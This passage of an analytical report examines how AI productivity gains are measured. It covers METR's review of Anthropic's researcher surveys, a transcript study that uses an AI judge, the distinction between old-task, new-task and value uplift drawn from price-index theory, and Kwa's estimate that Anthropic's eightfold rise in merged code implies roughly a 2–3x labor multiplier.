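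METR also doubted that staff could answer such questions accurately, citing its experience with developer trials. In the 2025 trial, developers overestimated how much time AI saved them, but the framing of this poll could have led employees to understate the model's abilities. A survey's purpose can therefore affect its answers even when the respondents and the AI system stay the same.

METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports that anyone had automated a major research field with it during months of public use. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review but did not do so, and removed nothing from it.

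Anthropic told METR that the respondent with the missing answer "was clearly answering something different", and METR expected Anthropic to correct the report. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic polled 18 people, about as small a sample as the one METR had criticized, and did not follow up on their answers. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of improvements to the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected that further discussion would have lowered these numbers, but published them unchanged.

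METR had also objected that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing researchers entirely. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview does treat a doubling in the pace of progress as a separate danger sign, and SiliconANGLE reports that in August 2026 the company still saw no doubling, though it was less confident than before. Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was "somewhat lower" than the 4x estimate, but it gives no corrected number. It cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate their gains, and notes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

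### An AI judge and 5,305 transcripts

Usage logs do not depend on anyone's memory. METR tested them as a substitute for trials, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. For each person and each day, the author of the study calculated

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

The method estimates time spent with AI by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting each one in which the person typed at least one message to Claude Code. A window counts only once, even if the person was directing several agents. Someone who typed messages in twelve windows would be counted as working for two hours. This overstates the time behind a single quick message and misses half an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

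Estimating the time without AI takes two steps. GPT-4o first shortens each transcript by summarizing the agent's actions while keeping the code changes. GPT-5, acting as the judge, then identifies which requests succeeded and estimates how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have taken to produce the same successful output. If the judge's estimates for the twelve-window day add up to eight hours, the time savings factor is 4.

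The judge has instructions to leave out work that would not have existed without the agent, or that came to nothing:

- requests that failed or that the user abandoned
- setting up and managing the agents
- explanations of code that the agent wrote in the same session
- repairs to trivial bugs that an experienced engineer would not have made
- the writing of plans in more detail than a person would need

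The author checked the judge against 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated the time for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated it for eight more from the resulting pull requests and issues alone. The judge's answers were typically within a factor of two to three of the human estimates, and the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.83, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

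A high correlation shows that the judge can tell large jobs from small ones. It would be just as high if the judge doubled every estimate, and the judge gave a longer time than the human in most of the 34 cases. The human figures are also estimates, not measured working times. The author concludes that the method can help distinguish time savings of 1x, 10x and 100x, but that an individual's result is only approximate.

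The time savings factors for the seven people ranged from about 1.5x to about 13x. The person with the highest factor averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once while working with Claude Code, and the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running agents in parallel may explain part of that person's lead, but seven people are too few to separate this effect from differences in their work. Some of the additional tasks may also have been less valuable.

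### Why 13x is a soft upper bound

The author calls the time savings factor a soft upper bound on a person's uplift, and believes the true productivity gain was much smaller. One reason is that the judge tends to overestimate. It usually treats a request as successful if the user leaves without complaining. It also reads each transcript separately, so it can credit both a failed attempt and the retry in a new session. Even an accurate estimate of how long a task would take a typical experienced engineer would be too long for staff who specialize in that task.

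Another reason is that some of the work would never have been done without AI. Of the eight pull requests that one staff member assessed, 3.5 fell into this category, and they made up about 47% of the judged time. Nearly half of the apparent saving therefore came from avoiding manual work that nobody would have done.

Transcripts also exclude the rest of the working day. The author gives the example of a researcher who codes with Claude Code for four hours at 4x and spends four hours in meetings at 1x. Without AI, the same work would have taken 20 hours (4 × 4 + 4 × 1), so the overall speedup is 2.5x. Someone who spent half the day coding before adopting AI would get only 1.6x from the same coding speedup, because coding made up half of their original work rather than 16 of 20 hours. The coding speedup is only an approximate upper bound on the overall speedup, because people may also use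 AI for other things, such as writing or analysis in a chat window, and could save even more time there. The author thinks that was unlikely for these seven.

Several staff members also estimated, at the end of a working day or the next morning, how many times faster Claude Code had made that day's tasks. All of their estimates were lower than the point estimates from the transcripts, and most were below the 90% confidence intervals. METR's employees are unusually cautious about AI's effect, so they may have guessed too low. But if people usually overestimate the time AI saves them, the transcript method overestimates it even more.

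### Using one measured gap to correct other answers

METR knows of only one study, its own early-2025 trial, that both asked people to estimate AI's effect on their work and measured that effect experimentally. Developers in the trial believed that AI had cut the time they needed by 20%, but it had increased that time by 19%. Using this gap to correct later survey answers, including the 4x from Anthropic's staff, would mean relying on a single study.

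Some correction to self-reported gains is reasonable. The developers still held their mistaken belief after about twenty hours of work with AI allowed, so the error was more than a first impression. Even with better tools, people cannot observe how long a task would have taken without AI. METR also finds that surveys generally report larger effects than field experiments, but the comparison is weak because most of the experiments tested tools from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys came later.

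A single gap between believed and actual time does not determine how to correct other self-reports. Tasks took 1.49 times as long as the developers believed (1.19 / 0.80), so one could divide every reported speed by 1.49. One could also add 39 percentage points to the reported time, expressed as a percentage of the time without AI. The two methods give the same result for the original trial, but their results diverge as the reported speed rises.

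| Reported speed | Divided by 1.49 | With 39 points added to the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 1.0x | 0.95x |
| 2x | 1.3x | 1.1x |
| 4x | 2.7x | 1.6x |
| 10x | 6.7x | 2.0x |

The second method never gives a result above 2.6x, however large the true speedup, so it cannot be right for very capable tools. The first is more reasonable but still uncertain. The confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the divisor could be between about 1.3 and 1.7, and 4x would be corrected to between 2.3x and 3.1x. That range accounts only for the statistical noise in one trial of sixteen people.

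The size of the error has probably changed since then as well. Platformer asks how different the trial's results would be with Claude Opus 4.5. With the older models, the true effect was small enough for people to mistake a loss for a gain. Someone who finishes a week's work in an afternoon may misjudge how much time AI saved, but is unlikely to be wrong that it saved time. People also don't always overestimate the benefit, since the freelancers in the 2022 Copilot trial underestimated their gain.

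The questions also differed, since METR's developers estimated the time saved on tasks they had listed in advance, while Anthropic's researchers estimated a multiple of output across their projects. METR's result is also now well known, and respondents who have heard of it may already have lowered their answers, as METR's own staff perhaps did, in which case a further correction would count the same bias twice.

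The 2025 gap gives modelers good reason to consider values well below 4x, but it is a poor basis for choosing 2.7x instead. New measurements would help more than a better formula. The transcript study suggests comparing its time savings factors with the results of a randomized trial. If participants in that trial also estimated their own speedup, the trial would provide a second measurement of the gap between estimated and actual speedup, this time for current tools.

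## From time saved on tasks to the value of a person's work

People change what they do once AI makes some tasks quick, so an estimate of time saved depends on which tasks it covers. In a note of May 2026, METR distinguishes three quantities. Old-task uplift is how much faster AI makes the tasks that filled a typical day before AI. New-task uplift is how much faster it makes the tasks a person chooses once AI is available, including any they still do by hand. Value uplift is how much more a day's work is worth with AI than without it, if the person can choose different tasks in each case. METR shows that, under some simplifying assumptions,

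old-task uplift ≤ value uplift ≤ new-task uplift

### One researcher and three answers

Take again the researcher who spends half of an eight-hour day on code and half on other work, and whose coding becomes four times as fast with AI. Call whatever the researcher can do by hand in an hour one unit. The value of the day's work follows the equal-weight Cobb-Douglas formula:

value = √(units of code × units of other work)

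With this formula, the best choice is always to spend half the day on each kind of work, however fast the coding goes.

| | Code | Other work | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 4 units | 4 units | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| New tasks | 16 units | 4 units | 20 | 8 | 8 |

The old-task uplift is 1.6x (8/5), the value uplift is 2x, and the new-task uplift is 2.5x (20/8).

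Value uplift can't be lower than 1.6x, because the researcher could use AI to finish the old tasks in five hours and spend the other three on more of the same mix. That day would contain 6.4 units of each kind of work and be worth 6.4, or 1.6 times the old value. The researcher would choose a different mix only if it were worth at least as much.

The upper limit comes from the choice the researcher made before AI. In eight hours by hand, the researcher could have done a scaled-down version of the new tasks, with 6.4 units of code and 1.6 of other work. That day would have been worth √(6.4 × 1.6) = 3.2, and the researcher chose one worth 4 instead. The new day is worth 2.5 times as much as the rejected day, but only twice as much as the chosen one. New-task uplift is too high because it compares the new day with 20 hours of manual work that nobody would have planned. To reach a value of 8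 without AI, the researcher would do 8 units of each kind, which takes 16 hours.

### The area under a demand curve

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) present the same argument as a demand curve in *Formal Uplift*, the mathematical companion to METR's note. The curve shows how many units of a task a person does, depending on how long each unit takes. The researcher always spends four hours on code, so if a unit of code takes t hours, the researcher does 4/t units.

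Suppose the time needed for a unit falls gradually from an hour to a quarter of an hour. Each small reduction saves time on all the units the researcher is doing at that point, so the total gain is the area under the curve between these two times, 4 × ln 4, or about 5.5 hours a day. The two time-based measures replace this area with rectangles.

- The old-task rectangle is 4 units × ¾ hour = 3 hours. It leaves out the gain from the 12 units that the researcher added as code became cheaper.
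- The new-task rectangle is 16 units × ¾ hour = 12 hours. It counts a full 45-minute saving on every unit, even those that only became worth doing when the cost had nearly reached 15 minutes.

The three areas are measured in hours, whereas the 2x above is a ratio. The areas also require a slightly different assumption, that an hour of spare time is always worth the same. For both reasons, the 5.5 hours do not convert directly into the 2x.

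### The theory of price indices

METR credits the ordering to the economist Konüs, who worked it out in 1924 for the cost of living. In his setting, prices correspond to the time tasks take, a household's purchases to the tasks themselves, and its budget to the working day. *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* (Diewert, 2021) sets out the modern version. The Laspeyres index measures inflation using the goods people bought before prices changed, and the Paasche index uses the goods they bought afterward. Old-task uplift is the inverse of the Laspeyres index, and new-task uplift is the inverse of the Paasche index.

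Diewert recommends the geometric mean of the two indices as an approximation to the true cost of living when they are fairly close together. In the example, the geometric mean, √(1.6 × 2.5) = 2, exactly equals the true value uplift because code and other work have equal weights. In Cunningham's Cobb-Douglas case of a fivefold speedup on 10% of the day, old-task uplift is 1.09x and new-task uplift is 1.4x. Their geometric mean is 1.23x, compared with a true value uplift of 1.17x. A modeler who has both measurements for the same people could use the geometric mean as a first estimate, with less confidence the further apart the two measurements are.

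The ordering depends on four assumptions: people allocate their time to maximize value, they know how much faster AI makes each task, AI never makes a task slower, and doubling the amount of every kind of work doubles the total value.

### How far apart the three measures can be

METR's first example is a software engineer who spends half the day on documents and half on pull requests. If AI doubles the speed of pull requests, uplift is 33% on the old tasks and 50% on the new ones. In a more extreme example, a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI. The uplifts are 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. The table extends the calculation to other speeds using the same value formula.

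| Speedup on half of the old day | Old-task uplift | Value uplift | New-task uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x (METR's first example) | 1.33x | 1.41x | 1.5x |
| 4x (the researcher above) | 1.6x | 2x | 2.5x |
| 5x (METR's extreme example) | 1.67x | 2.24x | 3x |
| 20x | 1.9x | 4.5x | 10.5x |

Old-task uplift cannot exceed 2x here, because AI does not speed up the other half of the old day, but new-task uplift has no such limit. When tools gave modest speedups, it mattered little which of the three uplifts a study measured. With a 20x speedup, the highest is more than five times the lowest.

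Value uplift also depends on how easily extra code can substitute for other work. Cunningham points out that researchers can infer this from how the share of time people spend on the faster task changes when they get AI. The next table shows this inference for the researcher whose coding becomes four times as fast.

| Share of the day spent coding with AI | Implied elasticity of substitution | Old-task uplift | Value uplift | New-task uplift |
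|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.5 | 1.6x | 1.8x | 2x |
| 50% | 1 | 1.6x | 2x | 2.5x |
| 80% | 2 | 1.6x | 2.5x | 3.4x |

A company could collect these time shares fairly easily. But Cunningham warns that a single elasticity may not describe very large speedups, because people may respond differently when a task first becomes quick enough to be worth doing.

### Cadillac tasks

Cunningham compares AI's effect to making a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota. A Toyota driver who then switches to the Cadillac gains something, but less than the old price difference, because the driver had been unwilling to pay it. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that a person does only because AI has made it faster, and that adds much less value than the time saving suggests.

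In its survey report, METR gives the example of an academic who spends 10% of the week building a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. New-task uplift for the week is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9x. In a 40-hour week, the website takes 4 hours with AI and would have taken 120 without it. The academic's choices show that the website is worth at least 4 hours of other work, but less than 120. If AI doesn't help with the other 36 hours, value uplift could be anywhere from 1x to 3.9x.

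Economists face the same problem when a new product enters a price index. Diewert describes one solution, the reservation price, which is the lowest price at which people would not buy the product. For a task, the equivalent is the longest time a person would have spent doing it by hand. If the academic would have spent up to 10 hours on the website, the week's value uplift is (36 + 10)/40, or 1.15x. A survey could ask for this limit directly, although people may find it no easier to estimate than the time they saved.

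Cunningham also suggests adding a delay to each task, such as five minutes of CAPTCHAs. If people drop a task because of a short delay, the task was worth little more than the time it took.

In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began making personal apps with Claude Code once Anthropic's Opus 4.5 could produce a working one at the first attempt. Each app would once have taken months. Earlier tools had reduced the effort, but not enough to make the apps worthwhile, which suggests that the apps were never worth much. Cunningham and Whitfill think such tasks may partly explain why workers report feeling two to ten times as productive while national productivity has grown only modestly.

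Some of the work AI makes possible is valuable, though. A laboratory might run an important experiment that its staff could not have coded by hand in time. If a task was impossible without AI, the time it would take by hand is infinite and new-task uplift is meaningless, so somebody has to judge the value of the result directly.

### Anthropic's estimate of a 17% gain

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) converts time savings on individual tasks into a gain for the whole US economy in three steps.

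1. Anthropic sampled 100,000 conversations with Claude and matched them to tasks in O*NET, a US database of what each occupation involves. By METR's account, the matched tasks make up about 11% of work, weighted by wages.
2. Claude estimated how long the work in each conversation took and how long a professional would have needed without AI. The average time saving was 80%, a speedup of 5x.
3. Anthropic combined the two with Hulten's theorem, which in this use multiplies each task's share of work by the logarithm of its speedup. The result is 0.11 × ln 5, or about 0.18, which METR describes as a gain of roughly 17%.

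Anthropic estimates that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth for ten years, assuming that the whole economy adopts AI in that time and that the AI does not improve. Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, but it is exact in the Cobb-Douglas case. For the researcher above, the theorem gives a log value uplift of 0.5 × ln 4 = ln 2, which is an uplift of 2x.

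METR thinks the estimate is probably too high, because the 5x figure comes from tasks that people chose to bring to Claude. Each O*NET task is a group of tasks. One covers preparing invoices, reports, memos, letters and financial statements, so a large saving on the documents people bring to Claude may not apply to the rest. Using the 11% share, which describes how people divided their time before AI, might by itself make the estimate too low, like old-task uplift.

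If the 5x speedup applies to only a quarter of the old work in each group, and the rest is no faster, the gain falls to 0.0275 × ln 5, or about 4%. METR points out that if people shift far enough toward the tasks AI does well within each group, even an enormous speedup in the conversations can come with almost no gain in value.

Anthropic acknowledges that its method treats the sampled conversations as typical of each task, and that people probably use Claude where they expect it to help most. The conversations also leave out the time people spend checking and finishing the work elsewhere. METR argues convincingly for the direction of the error but did not measure its size.

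Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, repeated the calculation with different assumptions about how easily tasks within an occupation replace one another. The extra growth was 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points a year at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and 2.2 to 2.6 points at 1.5. Allowing for tasks at which Claude fails reduced the original 1.8 points to between 1.0 and 1.2. METR's objection still applies to all of these versions, because each uses a single speedup for everything in an O*NET group.

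The result also depends on how rare tasks are treated. Appel and colleagues counted a task only if it appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations, a threshold they chose because it reproduced the earlier 1.8 points. Lowering the threshold to 15 would have given about 5 points a year.

The same mistake is easy to make on a smaller scale, for example by applying the speedup seen when researchers at an AI company work with coding agents to the share of time they spent coding before they had AI. Their sessions with agents contain the code that agents write well, plus some that nobody would have written by hand, so the speedup may not apply to the coding they did before.

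### What each kind of study comes closest to measuring

| Evidence | Closest quantity | Main complication |
|---|---|---|
| Timed trials of a set task | Old-task uplift for that task | One task does not represent a working day |
| METR's early-2025 trial | Old-task uplift | Developers already had AI when they listed their tasks |
| METR's repeat of the trial | Between old-task and new-task uplift | Developers withheld tasks that suited AI |
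| Survey questions about speed | New-task uplift | People may misjudge the time they would have needed |
| Survey questions about value | Value uplift | Value is hard to estimate |
| Transcripts and merged code, with estimated time by hand | New-task uplift | They cover only part of the person's work |
| Anthropic's economy-wide estimate | A mixture | Old time shares, but speedups from new tasks |
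| Counts of code or pull requests | None of the three | Each unit counts equally, whatever its value |

METR thinks the tasks in both of its trials probably fell between the old and the new mix. In early 2025, AI did not seem to be changing which tasks developers chose, so all three quantities would have been similar. This was no longer true in METR's second trial.

Anthropic's August 2025 questionnaire did not specify which tasks employees should consider when reporting their productivity gains. METR guesses that they had their current tasks in mind, which would make their answers estimates of new-task uplift. The later question about projects they would have worked on anyway comes closer to measuring old-task uplift.

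In METR's own survey, the medians were higher for speed (3x) than for value (1.4x to 2x), as the theory predicts. In METR's extreme example, a new-task uplift of 3x corresponds to a value uplift of 2.24x, a little above the survey medians for value. Cadillac tasks could explain the difference, but so could errors in the survey answers.

Epoch AI adapted the method of METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) to study 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex. On 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, the contributors produced code that would have taken an experienced engineer more than 24 hours by hand, up from 2% a year earlier. These estimates give only an upper bound on the time saved. They are also rough, since the highest of three AI judges' estimates for the median pull request was 2.5 times the lowest.

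The increase in one kind of output can exceed all three measures. In the main example, the researcher writes four times as much code as before, while new-task uplift is 2.5x and value uplift is 2x. This is a reason to be cautious about any inference from lines of code.

### When the ordering can reverse

Mistaken beliefs can reverse the ordering. Suppose AI makes the researcher's coding take 25% longer, but the researcher believes it is faster and increases coding from four hours a day to six. The old tasks would take nine hours instead of eight, so old-task uplift is 0.89x. The new day contains 4.8 units of code and 2 units of other work, which would take 6.8 hours by hand, so new-task uplift is 0.85x. Value falls to √(4.8 × 2) = 3.1, or 0.77x the original value, which is below both uplifts. Developers in METR's 2025 trial kept using AI where it slowed them down, so this worry is not purely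 theoretical. People may also accept a loss today to learn a tool they expect to need later.

The ordering can fail even when people judge AI correctly. According to the National Research Council's *At What Price?* (2002), a review of how the United States measures consumer prices, the ordering is guaranteed only if people who become richer buy more of everything in the same proportions. But people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they become richer. A researcher may likewise need a fixed amount of code and have no use for more. With AI, the usual 4 units take one hour, which leaves seven hours for other work. Doing the same day's work by hand would take 11 hours, so new-task uplift is 11/8, or about 1.4x, which is lower than the old-task uplift, still 1.6x.

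People may also use the saved time for something their employer does not value. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in 2025. Those who had used generative AI in the previous week said it had cut their working time by an average of 3.8%, but the correlation between the time they saved and the change in their output was 0.008. Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the gain as leisure during working hours. Errors in the answers would also push the correlation toward zero, and 36% of users said their output had fallen, which suggests some found the question confusing. The survey covers the whole workforce, and researchers at an AI company may have stronger reasons to spend the saved time on more research. If the researcher in the main example instead took the three saved hours as leisure, the day's research would be worth the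 same as before AI.

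## Anthropic's eightfold rise in code and what it implies

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents. It gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and 2021 to 2025 in another. Kwa uses 2021 to 2024, which fits Anthropic's statement that output per engineer stayed flat over those years. Most of the rise came in 2026. Output was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

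By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before the launch of Claude Code in February 2025. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* had estimated about 50% in 2025. Anthropic's leaders have given figures of 90% or more, but those also include scripts and experimental code.

The share of code written by AI is a poor guide to productivity. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to generate code of very low value. The share is also hard to interpret by itself. If each engineer's output is eight times its old level, the 20% not credited to Claude is 1.6 times everything an engineer used to write, yet engineers are surely not typing more than before. Anthropic explains that this 20% includes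 automatically generated files, and that its tracking misses some of Claude's work.

Anthropic also warns that the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. It adds that the rise still indicates an acceleration, and that it does not reward staff for writing more lines. In July 2026 Kwa tried to estimate how large the gain would be if the new code were as good as the old.

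### The square root of eight

The researcher in the earlier example wrote four times as much code with AI and produced twice as much value. Kwa applies the same Cobb-Douglas formula to Anthropic's figure:

value = code^β × other work^(1−β)

β is the share of working time that researchers spent on code before AI. If code output rises by a factor of M and other work stays the same, value rises by a factor of M^β. With β at 0.5 and M at 8, value rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.83. This labor multiplier, which Kwa calls serial researcher uplift, is not yet an estimate of the pace of research.

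The 0.5 share of time spent coding before AI is roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable, and Kwa is substantially uncertain about it. If researchers spent a third of their time coding, the multiplier is 8^(1/3), or 2x. If they spent 60%, it is 3.5x. Kwa holds the share at 0.5 for simplicity and says a more thorough analysis should vary it.

### Why the elasticity hardly matters

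Cobb-Douglas fixes the elasticity of substitution at 1, and nobody has measured the elasticity between coding and the rest of AI research. Kwa therefore repeats the calculation with the general constant-elasticity formula:

value = [β × code^r + (1 − β) × other^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

- β is again the share of time spent coding before AI.
- "Code" and "other" are the amounts of each kind of work, relative to their levels before AI.
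- σ is the elasticity of substitution between them.

Suppose AI makes coding g times as fast per hour and does nothing for other work. If researchers divide their time in the most valuable way, their labor multiplier U and their rise in code M are

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Anthropic published M but not g. Kwa sets M to 8 and β to 0.5, then solves for the other two quantities at each value of the elasticity.

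| Elasticity σ | Coding speedup g | Share of time spent coding with AI | Labor multiplier U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

At an elasticity of 0.5, extra code is worth little without more of everything else, so researchers cut coding from 50% of their time to 17%. To write eight times as much code in about a third of the time they used to spend on it, they must code 23 times as fast. At an elasticity of 2, code can substitute for other work, so they raise coding to 83% of their time and need to code only 4.8 times as fast. The two speedups are worth about the same overall because the larger one applies to work of lower marginal value.

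The eightfold rise in code means that coding and other research work can't be perfect complements. If they were, researchers would have no use for more than twice the code, because they could at most double their other work even if coding took no time. Kwa also thinks it reasonable to assume that Anthropic's staff code less than 23 times as fast as before and spend more than 17% of their time coding, which implies an elasticity of substitution of at least 0.5.

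The stability is partly luck. For elasticities near 1, Kwa derives the approximation

change in ln U ≈ β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The square bracket is zero when ln M is 2, or when code rises by a factor of e², about 7.4x. At 8x the bracket is only 0.08, so raising the elasticity by 1 changes the multiplier by about 2%. For rises further from 7.4x, the choice of elasticity could change the multiplier much more.

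| Rise in code M | U at σ = 0.5 | U at σ = 1 | U at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.9x | 1.7x | 1.6x |
| 8x | 2.7x | 2.8x | 2.9x |
| 30x | 3.5x | 5.5x | 8.5x |

Kwa's simple extrapolation puts the rise above 10x by the end of June 2026. If the rise continues, the elasticity will soon matter again.

### Code output or coding speed

A modeler could instead start from coding speed, which an AI judge could estimate from transcripts, for example. Kwa argues that code output is the better input. If someone had measured an eightfold coding speedup, the labor multiplier would be 2.2x at an elasticity of 0.5 and 4.5x at an elasticity of 2, a far wider range than an eightfold rise in output gives. Output gives a narrower range because it already reflects how people shifted their time after coding became faster, which is evidence of how much they value extra code.

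Data on output are also easier to collect, since a company can count merged lines without estimating how long the work would have taken by hand. But the inference only works if people allocate their time sensibly and a line of code is comparable to one written before. Kwa thinks estimates based on coding speed would have most of the same data problems.

### Low-stakes and high-stakes code

AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, and low-stakes code tends to be worth less per line. In a further version of the model, Kwa separates the two and assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. This version treats the two kinds of code as fairly strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and combines code as a whole with other work using a Cobb-Douglas function.

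Suppose researchers used to divide their coding time equally between the two.

1. For total lines to rise eightfold, low-stakes coding must become 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes coding 2.8 times.
2. Researchers then spend about a quarter of their coding time on low-stakes code. They write 11.8 times as much of it as before, and 4.2 times as much high-stakes code.
3. Because the two kinds are complements, the value of all this code rises only 6.2 times.
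4. The square root of 6.2 gives a labor multiplier of 2.49x.

Kwa gets 2.66x if low-stakes code took up 30% of coding time before AI and 2.33x if it took up 90%. Kwa rejects shares below 30% because they would require speedups of more than 45x on low-stakes code, and shares above 90% because researchers at AI companies do a lot of code review and run many large experiments.

This version is slightly inconsistent because Kwa weights the two kinds of code one way when dividing up researchers' time and another way when valuing the result. This matters whenever the shares are unequal. (Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did.) With the same weights throughout, the range is 2.40x to 2.76x, so the conclusion still holds.

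### Longer code for the same function

All of these results assume that new code is as concise as old code. METR's 2025 trial offers a rough check. Among the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI, Kwa estimated that pull requests contained 1.83 times as many added lines when AI was allowed (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57), though Kwa calls the central estimate "sketchy". Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise in code, and the model with two kinds of code then gives 1.84x to 2.08x.

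Kwa doubts that longer code inflates the eightfold figure by much more than a factor of two. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the baseline, and Kwa's impression is that newer models are not much wordier than earlier ones. If so, the later growth from 2.5x to 8x is mostly real. Even if the whole rise to 2.5x were padding, code would have grown 3.2-fold since, and the square root of 3.2 is 1.8. Kwa acknowledges, however, that researchers who generate code very quickly may stop reading it, and unread code can become bloated.

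Commenters on Kwa's post mostly guessed factors between 1.25 and 2.5. One suggested an inexpensive test in which an AI deletes as many lines as it can from large samples of human-written and AI-written code without changing what the programs do. Anthropic could run this test separately on its own research code and product code.

### Code that adds little to research

New code can be concise and still have little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. These Cadillac tasks have low but nonzero value. If AI makes such a task less than 25 times as fast, and a person still chooses it over writing core code by hand, then each hour the task would have taken by hand must be worth at least 4% of an hour spent writing core code by hand.

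The constant-elasticity formula already includes diminishing returns to extra code, so Kwa would discount the estimate further only if people write more low-value code than the formula allows for, which may well be happening. With equal weights, the multiplier falls to 2x if useful code has risen only fourfold, meaning that half of the eightfold output is padding or worthless. That is a large share, but it would result if code were 1.5 times as long as necessary and a quarter of what remained after removing the padding were useless.

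Code can also be valuable to Anthropic without advancing AI research. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes help customers but probably do little to speed up development of the next model. One commenter suspected that most of the new code is for products such as Claude Code. Kwa accepts that research would have sped up less if the gains were concentrated in jobs outside research.

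Anthropic's later workforce study compared agent-written and human-written code committed by the same person to the same directory in the same month. It found no difference in how often the two were deleted or reverted, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study. This is useful evidence about whether the code works, but weaker evidence about whether it was needed, because an unneeded dashboard can stay in a codebase for years without anyone deleting it.

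### Time spent on what is enjoyable

Kwa infers the value of code from the time people spend on it, so the inference fails if they spend that time for reasons other than the code's value. Coding with agents is often more fun than coding without them, and people may also use agents out of habit or because of company policy. The developers in METR's 2025 study kept using AI where it slowed them down. Kwa attributes this partly to inexperience, which Anthropic's staff do not share, but expects this kind of distortion to grow as the tools improve.

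Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time well and concludes that coding and other work cannot be strong complements. One commenter replied that someone confident that they are strong complements should instead conclude that researchers divide their time badly. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 for software production, which gives some reason to take this objection seriously. In Kwa's model, an elasticity that low would require a coding speedup of well over 100x. However, the estimate describes a whole production process, not one researcher's day, so it does not refute Kwa's lower limit of 0.5.

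Kwa and Cunningham both suggest inferring the elasticity from how much time people now spend coding. The available evidence for Anthropic is indirect. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. That would fit a move away from coding and an elasticity below 1, but the company also tripled in size over the year, and larger companies tend to hold more meetings. Park reports that managing agents, for example by planning for them or building dashboards to monitor them, grew from 10% to 22% of the work in a sample of chats. Some of this work may produce merged code that only helps produce other code.

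### The count of contributors

Anthropic divides its code by the number of "active contributors", meaning everyone who wrote any merged code in the previous twelve months. The average understates the gain for engineers if salespeople have started to contribute small changes, and overstates it if occasional contributors have dropped out. Kwa thinks a large distortion of that kind is unlikely.

The workforce study supports Kwa on this point. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. According to Park, the study compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who did not, and the amount of code the adopters added increased greatly. Adoption was not random, so the comparison cannot establish how much of the increase AI caused, but a change in who counts as a contributor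 cannot explain it. Hiring has also changed, with junior staff falling from 21% to 14% of technical employees, but this shift is far too small to account for an eightfold rise.

How the gain is spread among contributors matters more. Anthropic attributes the eightfold rise to "the typical engineer", but Kwa notes that the figure is based on averages rather than medians. Suppose half of the contributors write 15 times as much code as before and half write the same amount as before. The average rise is still eightfold. But if each person's multiplier is the square root of their increase in code, to account for diminishing returns, the average multiplier is (√15 + 1)/2, or about 2.4x.

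### Help with other work

The 2.83x estimate holds only if AI does not speed up reading, planning, writing or interpreting results. If AI makes that work even 1.3 times as fast, the Cobb-Douglas estimate rises to √(8 × 1.3), or 3.22x. Anthropic's research staff reported a median gain of 4x in March 2026. With an eightfold rise in code, the same formula gives 4x only if their other work is twice as fast.

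AI probably helps researchers with more than coding, but there is little evidence of how much. Anthropic asked its models what to do next at 129 moments when its researchers had pursued an unhelpful direction. A separate Claude rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 64% of cases. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had already made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. A researcher could gain from a second opinion of that quality, although time spent considering poor suggestions would offset some of the benefit.

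### Disagreement over a single measure

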